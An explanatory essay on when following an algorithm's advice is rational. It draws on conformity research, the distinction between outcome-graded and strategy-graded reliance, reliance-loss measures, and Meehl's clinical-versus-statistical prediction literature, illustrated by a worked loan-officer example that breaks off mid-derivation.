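# When following an algorithm's advice is justified: deference under uncertainty and on objective tasks

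## The claim and the terms it depends on

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation from an automated system to a person who makes the decision. Here, *algorithm* means any automated adviser, from a statistical formula to a language model (a system that answers questions in ordinary text). *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists experiments on such advice in settings including lending, pretrial detention, fraud detection and sepsis treatment.

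A person usually makes the final decision in the hope that they will catch the algorithm's mistakes, but they often miss them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes two opposite tendencies that research has found. In algorithm aversion, people ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can make mistakes. In automation bias, they comply too readily, for instance by acting on a wrong recommendation and overlooking outside information that contradicts it.

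It is tempting to conclude that anyone who follows a wrong recommendation has reasoned badly, but that is too quick. A patient who follows a good doctor's mistaken diagnosis has usually done nothing foolish. One argument tries to separate the foolish cases from the others by looking at the task:

1. On a hard judgement under uncertainty, the algorithm may have better information than the person, or make better use of the same information.
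2. A person with reason to believe this acts sensibly in following the algorithm, even on the occasions when it turns out to be wrong.
3. On a task whose answer the person can plainly see, the algorithm has nothing to add.
4. So a person who follows a wrong answer on such a task cannot be responding to the algorithm's superior information, and their following is irrational.

A worker labeling photographs on a gig platform sees a picture of a bicycle against a white wall. The algorithm suggests the label "bus", and the worker clicks "bus". A loan officer reads an applicant's file and expects the applicant to default, but the bank's scoring formula predicts repayment. The officer makes the loan, and the applicant defaults a year later. Both people gave up their own opinion for an algorithm's wrong answer, but on this argument only the worker acted unreasonably.

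Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson use a similar contrast to explain why they experiment on easy tasks. In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), they gave gig workers simple perceptual judgements, on which an algorithm's mistakes are relatively visible. In *When Algorithms Lead & Humans Follow* (2024), Zalmanson explicitly distinguishes overriding one's own judgement to adopt an obviously wrong recommendation, on a task one can do well unaided, from "justifiable" adherence (his quotation marks) on complex tasks, where people may reasonably assume that the algorithm is more capable than they are. He counts this adherence as justifiable even when the advice is wrong.

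When the loan officer follows the formula, an observer cannot tell whether he took it as good evidence or merely gave in, because both produce the same decision. The easy task, the photograph of the bicycle, should rule out the first explanation, but only if the worker believes that the algorithm has nothing to add. Zalmanson reports that in his main experiment, people followed the algorithm even on simple images because they believed it had superior capabilities. The worker may therefore not believe step 3 even when it is true of the picture.

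Zalmanson's abstract also does not include the claim that the worker is irrational. That further claim needs its own defence, since a worker who expects a penalty for disagreeing may have a good reason to click "bus".

### Deference, reliance and conformity

Deference means adopting the algorithm's answer in place of one's own because it is the algorithm's. If the loan officer sees the score, rechecks the file and changes his mind because he finds a second salary he had overlooked, he has not deferred to the algorithm, even though the score prompted him to look again.

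Reliance, which is easier to observe, is how often a person takes the algorithm's answer when it differs from their own. To measure it, an experimenter needs to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) uses a common design in which participants answer a question, see advice and then answer again. When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers record this as the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 400, sees 600 and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A high weight does not prove deference, because the person may have reconsidered the question and found the advice right.

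Over-reliance means following the algorithm more than one should, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how much one should follow it. Fok and Weld describe over-reliance as trusting the AI even when it errs. Read literally, that description applies to both the loan officer and the worker. Under a rival standard, whether they over-relied depends on what each of them could have expected of the algorithm beforehand.

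Conformity means giving another's answer against the judgement one would have reached alone, whether or not one has come to believe it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a paper about moral decisions, uses "algorithmic conformity" for changes in human decision-making under the influence of AI-based systems generally, and cites Liel and Zalmanson for the phrase. Liel and Zalmanson use it more narrowly, only for cases involving an obvious error on an easy task. The loan officer fits only the broad sense, so a finding about one sense does not automatically apply to the other.

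### Informational and normative influence

The social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew the standard distinction between people's reasons for conforming. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) defines informational influence as an influence to accept what another person offers "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is an influence to meet others' positive expectations, the ones whose disappointment brings alienation. In practice, it means going along to avoid the discomfort or other bad consequences of disagreeing. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can repeat in public what they privately disbelieve, or accept an opponent's belief as evidence while having no wish to agree with him.

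Deutsch and Gerard adapted an experiment by Solomon Asch, in which a participant matches a line to one of three others after hearing several confederates of the experimenter agree on a plainly wrong match. Over two series of 18 judgements, participants who sat face to face with the confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the confederates' direction. Others, who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw their neighbours' supposed answers only as lights on a panel, averaged 5.92. When the experimenters told participants behind partitions that they were a team competing for theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47.

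Deutsch and Gerard attribute at least part of the error that remained when participants sat behind partitions to informational influence, noting that Asch's participants made fewer than one error each when they judged alone. But they acknowledge that many participants did not realize their answers were anonymous. Some social pressure probably remained, so the 5.92 figure overstates the effect of information alone.

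Deutsch and Gerard also considered the influence of machines. Suppose a person judges which of two lines is longer in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and a measuring instrument that has always been right gives a different answer. The person might well change their mind, and Deutsch and Gerard thought one could hardly call this normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". In their view, a machine influences a judgement essentially by providing evidence.

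Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, dispute that for algorithms at work. They propose that algorithms exert normative pressure too, because workplaces and other social structures give them legitimacy, and they measure this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI. ERIM's *Under the Influence*, the abstract of a talk on related experiments, adds formal authority, the AI's perceived capacity to reward or penalize users depending on whether they follow its advice. A worker who thinks the platform docks pay for disagreement is under that kind of pressure even if they doubt the algorithm's accuracy.

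The wider evidence is mixed. According to the literature review in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conform less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but informational conformity to robots grows on highly uncertain tasks such as estimating emotions. Normative conformity to robots is generally weaker and increases when designers make the robots more human-like. One study in the review conflicts with these findings on both kinds of conformity. Its participants felt they belonged with several AI personas that shared their identity, but did not treat the personas' agreement as a sign of reliability.

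### Whether an answer exists and whether this person can see it

The argument contrasts hard judgement under uncertainty with tasks that have an objective answer. The psychology of groups has a distinction, associated with Patrick Laughlin, that at first looks the same. Laughlin's *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (2011) introduces a book on problems with demonstrably correct solutions. Psychologists call these intellective tasks and contrast them with judgement tasks, such as matters of taste or policy, where nobody can demonstrate that an answer is correct. Collins's *Group deliberation* gives an example from Laughlin's experiments, in which participants have to work out a hidden rule about playing cards, such as "even diamonds and odd hearts".

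The card problem is objective, but it may also be very hard. A solution is demonstrable if someone who has it can show it to the others, even if a particular person hasn't found it yet. Contrasting "objective" with "uncertain" therefore conflates whether there is a way to establish a correct answer with whether the answer seems obvious to the person deciding. Each can be true or false, which gives four combinations.

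| | The answer looks plain to this person | The answer does not look plain to this person |
|---|---|---|
| There is a way to establish a correct answer | Naming the object in a clear photograph | Counting a large crowd in a photograph |
| There is no way to establish a correct answer | A curator's certainty that one painting is more beautiful than another | A panel's indecision between the neediest and the ablest candidate for a scholarship |

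Crowd-counting does not fit the simple contrast. Bogert and colleagues asked participants how many people a photograph showed, and the publisher of the photographs had supplied the true number, so the task is as objective as labelling a bicycle. Yet a person looking at several hundred heads can be far off, and it is reasonable to suppose that a program built for counting will come closer. If the argument held that following an algorithm on objective tasks is irrational, it would be wrong about crowd-counting.

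The loan officer belongs in the same cell. The bank will eventually know whether the applicant defaults, so the standard example of judgement under uncertainty is also an objective task. The officer differs from the worker by column, and the argument makes sense only as a claim about columns.

The bottom row needs separate treatment because the comparison of reliability behind steps 1 and 2 cannot be made there. An algorithm cannot have a proven record of picking the more beautiful painting if nobody can establish which one that is. Some philosophers hold that moral or aesthetic questions have correct answers, and they may be right, but we would still need a way to score the adviser.

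A task can also change from hard to check to easy to check. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze, where the question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the algorithm only answers "yes", a person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the person can easily check the answer by tracing the path to see whether it runs through a wall, without having to solve the maze. This check can confirm the "yes" but can't refute it, since a faulty path does not show that no good path exists.

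The heading "looks plain" also covers cases where people are sure but wrong. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines feels sure that one is longer, but the instrument correctly shows that they are equal. This certainty may feel just like the worker's certainty about the bicycle. The two cases differ in how often people get the answer right. Liel and Zalmanson describe their participants as able to do the image tasks perfectly without support, whereas the illusion misleads nearly everyone. For step 3 to hold, "plainly see" has to mean that the person is sure and that people who are sure on this sort of task are almost always right.

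### The person's doubt, the noise in the outcome and doubt about the algorithm

"Uncertainty", like "objective", has more than one meaning. It can mean a person's doubt about their own answer. Deutsch and Gerard varied this doubt by having participants judge the lines either in view or from memory, a few seconds after the lines disappeared. Participants averaged 2.20 errors per series in the confederates' direction with the lines in view and 2.60 from memory. The gap is small, but it fits their hypothesis that people who are less sure of their own judgement are more open to both kinds of influence.

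Irreducible noise is the part of an outcome that no one could predict from the available information. Imagine a hundred loan applicants whose files look alike, ten of whom will default. A forecast of "will repay" for all of them is wrong ten times. No formula that uses only the files can do better, because nothing in them distinguishes the ten who will default. At most, one can correctly say that each applicant has a 10% chance of default. The amount of noise depends on the information available, so a call to an applicant's employer might reduce it.

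Noise and doubt vary independently. The number of heads in a photograph is fixed and could in principle be counted, so estimating it involves no noise, yet most people will doubt their guess. A loan officer with thirty years' experience may feel no doubt about an applicant whose chance of repaying is close to even.

A person may also doubt the algorithm, either its reliability in general or its reliability on the case at hand. Deutsch and Gerard treated the parallel doubt about other people in a separate hypothesis, for which they had no data. They proposed that the less sure a person is that others judge correctly, the less informational influence those others will have. They included this hypothesis to correct an assumption they found in Asch and in Leon Festinger, that group influence grows as a situation becomes less clear. If I find a question hard and can see that you find it equally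 hard, I have no reason to trust your answer over mine, though agreement among three uncertain people may be better evidence than one person's answer.

This matters for step 1 because a task's difficulty alone gives the loan officer no reason to follow the formula. Whatever makes a file hard for him to judge may also make the formula less accurate. He needs some reason to think the formula is more accurate than he is on such files.

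## Judging reliance by the outcome or by what could be expected

Researchers come close to describing "justifiable over-reliance", which sounds like a contradiction because nobody can justifiably follow an algorithm more than they should. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which models people who weigh the effort of solving a problem themselves, says they "may rationally defer to AI, leading to overreliance". Zalmanson similarly calls adherence to wrong advice on complex tasks "justifiable".

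Calling over-reliance justifiable is a contradiction only if both words are used to judge by the same standard. Suppose the loan officer follows the bank's formula because it has a much better record than he has, and the applicant defaults. His decision can be called over-reliance because the advice turned out to be wrong, and also justifiable because it was a sensible choice given what he knew.

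### Two standards

Fok and Weld name the two standards. Under the *outcome-graded* standard, a person relies appropriately if they accept the algorithm's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Under the *strategy-graded* standard, a person relies appropriately if they accept the advice when one could expect the algorithm to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

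Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard to the outcome-graded one for two reasons. First, nobody can apply the outcome-graded standard until the outcome is known. A patient who went to the best doctor in the world and had an unlucky outcome would have to conclude that she chose badly. Second, it can give different verdicts on identical cases. Suppose two loan applications have the same features and the algorithm gives the same forecast of repayment for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under this standard, accepting the forecast was appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second.

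The objection about timing is weaker, since many useful assessments have to wait for results. A bank can reasonably review its lending at the end of the year, for example. The objection about identical files is harder to answer, because people must be able to follow a standard for relying on advice, and no officer can follow the rule "accept the forecast for whichever of these two applicants will repay".

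Fok and Weld also describe a person who has been right 60% of the time, advised by an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of the answer, they should take the AI's. In the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong, their reliance is still inappropriate if judged by the outcome. The example is persuasive partly because the gap in accuracy is so wide that hardly anything the person could notice about a case would make their own answer more likely to be right than the AI's. With a narrower gap, what they can notice matters much more.

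The two standards agree about the photograph of the bicycle. The worker is almost always right about such pictures, so she should expect to do better than an algorithm that labels this one a bus, and the algorithm is in fact wrong. The standards disagree about the loan officer, so the argument about hard and easy tasks needs the strategy-graded one. The outcome-graded standard treats both people the same, because both accepted wrong advice.

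### A hundred loan files

Suppose the officer reads 100 applications and predicts whether each applicant will repay. Alone, he gets 60 right. The formula gets 80 right, and its errors are independent of his, so it is right on 80% of the files he gets right and 80% of those he gets wrong. The files fall into four groups, according to whether the officer and the formula are each right or wrong.

| | Officer right alone | Officer wrong alone |
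|---|---|---|
| Formula right | 48 | 32 |
| Formula wrong | 12 | 8 |

The officer and the formula agree on 56 files, 48 rightly and 8 wrongly, so following the formula changes nothing there. They disagree on the other 44, where the formula is right on 32 and the officer on 12. If he always follows the formula, he gets 80 files right instead of 60.

He can't do better if the 44 disagreements all look alike to him. If he follows the formula in a share *p* of them, he can expect 48 right answers from the files where they agree, 32*p* from the disagreements where the formula is right and 12(1 − *p*) from those where he is right. The total is 60 + 20*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. The table compares a few policies.

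| Policy on the 44 disagreements | Right answers out of 100 | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow | 60 | 0 | 32 |
| Follow on 33, picked at random | 75 | 9 | 8 |
| Always follow | 80 | 12 | 0 |
| Always know who is right | 92 | 0 | 0 |

Under the outcome-graded standard, the 12 files that the officer loses by always following the algorithm are cases of over-reliance. Yet always following gives the best results of his three policies, even though it involves the most over-reliance, and the policy with no over-reliance gives the worst.

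Judging reliance by the outcome can mislead. An officer who follows the formula's advice on 33 files chosen at random accepts wrong advice 9 times and rejects right advice 8 times. He would do better to trust the formula more, but a researcher counting his errors might tell him to trust it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out the same contradiction in published experiments. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. But when researchers apply the outcome-graded definition, most of the loss comes from people accepting the AI's mistakes, which counts as following it too much.

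To avoid both kinds of error, the officer would have to know for each file whether to follow the algorithm's advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, gives 0% as the optimal rate for both over-reliance and under-reliance, with the caveat that this requires well-calibrated AI and discerning users. That is a reasonable ideal for the team as a whole, but the officer could meet it as an individual standard only with information he doesn't have.

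The figure of 12 depends on the errors being independent. In practice, the officer and the formula will often be wrong about the same surprising applicants, so they will disagree less often. But however the errors overlap, the gains from always following the formula, minus the losses, equal the difference between the two accuracies, which here is 20 files.

### What experiments count as over-reliance

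Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. They assign ten studies to the "traditional view", ten to the "appropriateness view" and two to the "dominance view". Under all three views, reliance is judged by the outcome, because each decision is classified by whether the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer were correct.

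In the traditional view, a person over-relies whenever they give a wrong final answer after wrong advice. This includes the 8 files on which the officer had already made the same mistake on his own, so his over-reliance rises from 12 cases to 20. The appropriateness view leaves those 8 out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the narrower count, in which a person over-relies only if they start with the correct answer and change it after wrong advice. It notes that one cannot infer reliance when the first answer matches the advice. The narrower count is closer to deference, since someone who already had the same answer has not given up their own judgment.

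Studies that take the appropriateness view usually report two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the advice when they start out wrong and the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the advice is wrong. An officer who always follows scores 1 and 0, one who never follows scores 0 and 1, and one who follows on 33 files at random scores 0.75 and 0.25. The ratios add up to 1 for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, so a sum above 1 suggests that someone can. But you cannot tell from the ratios which of these officers gets 80 files right and which gets 60.

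The dominance view has a label relevant to the phrase "justifiable over-reliance": it uses "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where a person drops a wrong answer for correct advice. Here "over-reliance" describes the direction of the switch, and "beneficial" is the verdict on it. The phrase is therefore not contradictory, though the verdict still depends on the outcome.

Raees and Papangelis disagree with Fok and Weld about whether always following a system's advice can be appropriate. They write that users of a highly accurate system may accept everything it suggests and perform better as a result, but that this is not appropriate because the users are merely complying. This view has some merit from the bank's perspective. If the bank employs the officer to catch the formula's mistakes, an officer who always follows the formula catches none, and the bank could remove him without changing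 any decisions. That is a reason for the bank to redesign the job or give him better information, but not for him to overrule the formula on files where it is more likely to be right.

The same issue comes up in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to assess used-car prices with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Some participants also saw whether the AI's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the specifications. They followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the experimenters had made the AI equally accurate in both cases. Mishra and colleagues rightly conclude that seeing whether the assessments agreed did not help people spot errors. But following the advice less would have helped these participants only if they were right more often than the AI when they disagreed with it.

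Outcome grading is popular partly because correctness is easy to record. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) explains that researchers have no agreed normative rate of acceptance, so they often define over- and under-reliance by whether the AI's suggestion was correct. The strategy-graded alternative has had little influence on these experiments. Raees and Papangelis cite Guo and colleagues once, in passing, and do not cite Fok and Weld. Their review excluded purely theoretical papers, so it is better evidence about experimental practice than about the wider debate.

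In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose extending outcome grading to language models. They observe that much of what people ask these systems for, such as career advice, has no agreed correct answer. On their proposal, someone who relies on the model and does not achieve the desired outcome has over-relied. This makes the problem of luck worse, because more can go wrong between the advice and the outcome. A person might follow a sensible suggestion to accept a job, and then the employer goes bankrupt. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe over-reliance as relying on a model beyond its capabilities. That definition is closer to the strategy-graded standard, and under it this person would not have over-relied.

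### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues turn the strategy-graded idea into something an experimenter can calculate. They treat the person's own answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and ask how well a decision-maker chooses between them. Their *reliance level* is simply reliance written as a probability, where the upright bar means "given that":

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

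One way to judge a reliance level is to compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how often each recommender is right. The *rational baseline* is the best score this decision-maker can get without looking at individual cases, by always following the AI or always following the person. The *rational benchmark* is the score they can expect if they see each case and both recommendations, and always pick the one more likely to pay off. The reliance level this second policy produces is the appropriate one. People over-rely if their level is higher and under-rely if it is lower.

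In the loan example, the baseline is 80. If all the disagreements look alike, the benchmark is also 80, and the appropriate reliance level is 100%. Suppose instead that 11 of the 44 disagreements concern applicants with seasonal work, whose irregular income the formula handles poorly. The officer is right on 8 of these and the formula on 3. On the other 33, the officer is right on 4 and the formula on 29. A rational officer would trust himself on the seasonal workers and the formula on everyone else. He would get 48 + 8 + 29 = 85 files right, with a reliance level of 33 out of 44, or 75%.

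People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score a rational decision-maker could reach while following the AI as often as the real person did. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the *reliance loss*. The gap between this score and the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*. They divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 5 files in this example.

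| Officer | Reliance level | Files right | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 80 | 80 | 5/5 = 1 | 0 |
| Follows on 33 disagreements at random | 75% | 75 | 85 | 0 | 10/5 = 2 |

The officer who always follows the advice now over-relies, because he ignores a clue in the file and gets 5 fewer answers right than he could have. The officer who picks at random has exactly the appropriate reliance level but does worse. A good overall rate of reliance is therefore weak evidence that someone is relying well.

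Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoff because the wrong level of reliance can lower the payoff a lot or not at all. If neither the person nor the AI can do better than guessing, every level from 0% to 100% gives the same poor result. The payoff can also reflect unequal stakes, for instance if a default costs the bank more than turning away a good customer. The framework covers only choices between two answers, so it does not apply directly when people move their own numerical estimate part of the way towards the AI's.

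They used the framework to reanalyse three experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave participants multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants scored higher with this help than people or the AI did alone. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve scores overall. They helped when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that participants were relying on the AI too much.

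The reanalysis found that participants followed the AI more than the rational decision-maker would have, but that this barely lowered their scores. Accepting its recommendations on the wrong questions lowered them far more. This is probably because, when two advisers are about equally good, the extra recommendations a person accepts tend to be ones where the choice between advisers hardly matters. Telling these participants to trust the AI less would have barely improved their scores. They needed help recognising which questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

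The results were very different in Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment, where participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones with an AI that was consistently better at it. In all five conditions where participants saw AI advice, they did worse than they would have by always following the AI. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own opinions. This is close to the position of the officer whose files all look alike. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explanation, but a similar reliance loss.

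In the remaining experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

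These comparisons depend on what a rational person could have known, which is hard to estimate when almost every case is unique. The main estimate treats the recorded data as the true pattern. If each case occurs only once, this assumes that a rational person would have known who was right, which would raise the benchmark in the loan example from 85 to 92. The estimate therefore exaggerates how much participants could have gained by telling cases apart, and Guo and colleagues present it as an upper bound. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together to get a lower bound, and their conclusions held, including the large discrimination loss on the LSAT questions.

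### Whose expectation counts

The strategy-graded standard depends on what one could expect of the algorithm, and Fok and Weld ask what information that expectation should use. If it uses only past performance, the person does best by always following whichever has the better record, the algorithm or their own judgement. It might also use the features of the case. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it is unreliable there. The expectation might also take account of what the algorithm recommends. If an algorithm almost never gives a false positive, a person can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones. The algorithm's explanation could be used too, though Fok and Weld think it rarely helps unless it lets the person check the answer.

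This settles how much the expectation takes into account, but not whose information it uses. Following the algorithm could be justified in a *subjective* sense, by what the person believes about it; in an *evidential* sense, by the evidence available to them, however they interpret it; or in an *objective* sense, by how accurate the person and the algorithm are, even if nobody knows. The table applies these senses to officers who disagree with the formula about a file.

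| The officer's situation | Is following justified by his beliefs? | By his evidence? | By the true accuracies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has seen that the formula has a better record than his, and it is still better | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He has seen the same record, but an unannounced update has since ruined the formula | Yes | Yes | No |
| He has seen no record and trusts the formula for its polished screen, and it happens to be better | Yes | No | Yes |
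| He has seen the better record but is convinced, without grounds, that he knows better | No | Yes | Yes |

The rational decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework knows the true accuracies. This still differs from outcome grading, because a decision-maker who knows that the formula is right about 29 of 33 files doesn't know which 4 it gets wrong. But a real officer may have had no way to learn that the formula makes mistakes on seasonal work. In that case he has done nothing wrong, and his discrimination loss measures what better information could be worth to the bank.

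Judging reliance only by a person's beliefs is too lenient, because anyone sufficiently impressed by a machine would then be justified in following it. Fok and Weld warn that the team's performance may drop if people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's. A person can reason well from a foolish belief, and the fault is then in how they came to hold it.

Judging reliance by the true accuracies makes justification a matter of luck. An officer who trusts the formula because its screen looks polished gets 80 files right, as many as a colleague who has studied its record. But he would also have followed a formula with the same screen that was right about only 40 files, and would then have done worse than by ignoring it. His success depends on which formula the bank happened to buy. The applicants and the bank may care only that he got 80 right, but judging his way of deciding requires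 considering how it would have worked with the other formulas that, for all he knew, he might have been using.

Fok and Weld's objections to outcome grading also apply here. Two officers at different branches may have seen the same record and reasoned the same way, while an unannounced update has ruined the formula at one branch. Judged by the true accuracies, only one officer is justified, although neither could have known whether his formula was the ruined one. Anyone who thinks it unfair to judge identical loan files differently should find this unfair too.

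The best standard for judging a person's conduct is therefore the evidence available to them, though "available" is vague. An officer who leaves a report on the formula's errors unopened on his desk can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know about them. But it would be unreasonable to expect him to audit a formula that the bank keeps secret.

The worker labelling photographs has the photograph itself as evidence. She may believe that the algorithm is better than she is at identifying what a photograph shows, as many of Zalmanson's participants did, and that belief would explain why she clicks "bus". To justify the click, she would need evidence that the algorithm tends to be right when its label contradicts her judgement about pictures that look obvious to her.

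## How the difficulty of a task changes who is likelier to be right

The loan officer's position differs from the worker's because nothing in the file shows him that the formula is wrong. His reason for following it has to be evidence that formulas predict better than people on files like this one. Psychologists have collected such evidence since the 1920s, and it supports the first step of the argument fairly well. It gives less support to the looser idea that uncertainty itself favours the algorithm. The algorithm tends to have an advantage when a prediction is hard because there is a lot of information to combine, but if the difficulty comes from randomness in the outcome, it matters less whether one follows the algorithm or a person.

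### People against formulas

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace this comparison back to a study of 3,000 parolees that the Illinois parole board published in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted each prisoner's outcome by counting how many of 21 facts about him, such as his age and the nature of his crime, experts considered favourable. Prison psychiatrists predicted the same outcomes from their own impressions.

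Paul Meehl later gave hit rates for two psychiatrists, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Their predictions that a prisoner would succeed on parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. But their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everybody.

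The psychiatrists were making a *clinical* prediction, in which an expert combines the information mentally. A *statistical* prediction combines it by a fixed rule, such as a count, a table or an equation. In a 1954 book, Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing the two methods, depending on how strict the selection was. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinical ones or more accurate. The exception rested on a statistical error, and Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie.

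In one of the studies, Theodore Sarbin compared university counsellors with an equation that forecast first-year grades from only a student's school record and one aptitude test. The counsellors had both of these, plus more test scores, an eight-page personal record and an interview. Their forecasts for women correlated with actual grades at 0.69, against 0.70 for the equation. For men the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl treated the overall result as a tie in 1954, though Grove and Meehl count the difference for men as significant.

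Meehl was cautious about generalizing the result. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis, and he often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

A later and much broader review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), analysed studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. According to Grove and Meehl's summary of the same project, 64 of the 136 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%.

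In most of these studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians. The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula had no obvious feature in common that could be used to decide when to trust the expert. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

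This is good evidence for the officer, but in the 64 ties, a person who followed the formula would have predicted only about as well as before. Grove and Meehl had argued of the earlier studies that a tie should go to the formula because it usually costs less. That is a good reason for an institution to adopt a formula, but it doesn't show that an individual's predictions would improve. The counts show that formulas usually match or beat people on a range of hard predictions, but they don't sort the studies by difficulty, so they don't show whether the lead grows as predictions get harder.

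### Why people fall behind on hard predictions

People seem better at noticing relevant facts than at combining them. Meehl described a study in which skilled readers of case records rated several fairly complex factors in each client's first interview. A crude index built from their ratings correlated at 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from those interviews, their predictions had no validity and they disagreed with one another.

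A 1941 study supports the same conclusion. Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were highly interpretive judgements of the kind psychiatrists made every day. By Grove and Meehl's figures, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff were right about 45% of the time. The staff also judged how the treatment had turned out, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were.

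One reason for the difference is that people are inconsistent. If the loan officer forgets a pile of files, rereads it a month later and reverses 20% of his forecasts, one of the two forecasts for each reversed file must differ from the best prediction the file allows. So at least 10% of his forecasts across both readings differ from it, even if all his consistent forecasts match it. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same file.

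People also give facts the wrong weight. An interview, for example, may make a strong impression but predict very little. Yet even a formula that weights every variable equally can outpredict people, as Bogert and colleagues note the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979. Grove and Meehl found that optimised weights did better than plain sums, though they would not expect a large gain. This suggests that much of people's disadvantage comes from changing the weights from one case to the next.

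The officer gets too little feedback for experience to correct these faults quickly. He waits a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults, and he never learns whether the applicants he turned away would have repaid. If he wrongly refuses people with seasonal work, he won't find out. This would explain why experience made so little difference in Grove and Meehl's studies, although their figures don't test this.

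Random outcomes may make learning harder still. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites two studies in which human adjustments made forecasts less accurate, mostly because people read patterns into random fluctuations. It also cites Fildes and colleagues, who instead attributed the loss of accuracy to forecasters being too optimistic and making small changes to feel that the forecast was theirs.

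The case for deferring to an algorithm is weaker when it gives inconsistent answers or hasn't been fitted to relevant past cases. A credit formula always gives the same answer for the same application, and its weights come from thousands of past loans. A general-purpose language model may answer the same question differently each time, and it may not have been fitted to the bank's loans. It may still predict better than the loan officer, and it can use written material that an equation can't. But the success of parole tables and equations that predict grades doesn't show that it will, so someone would have to compare its forecasts with the officer's on the same files.

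### Separating difficulty from noise

Difficulty and noise affect accuracy in different ways, as a short calculation shows. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant will repay, the best possible prediction is the answer that the information in the applicant's file makes more likely. Let *q* be the chance that this prediction is correct. It ranges from 0.5, when the file is no help at all, to 1, when there is no noise. It can't be lower than 0.5, because then the opposite answer would be the best prediction.

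Let *a* be the chance that a judge, whether a person or an algorithm, gives the best possible prediction. A judge can be right by giving the best prediction and seeing it come true, which has probability *aq*. A judge can also be right by luck, when they miss the best prediction and it fails, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). Adding these gives:

accuracy = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 2(*q* − 0.5)(*a* − 0.5)

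The multiplication assumes that the judge knows nothing about the outcome beyond what is in the file. Subtracting the person's accuracy from the algorithm's gives the algorithm's lead:

lead = (2*q* − 1)(*a* of the algorithm − *a* of the person)

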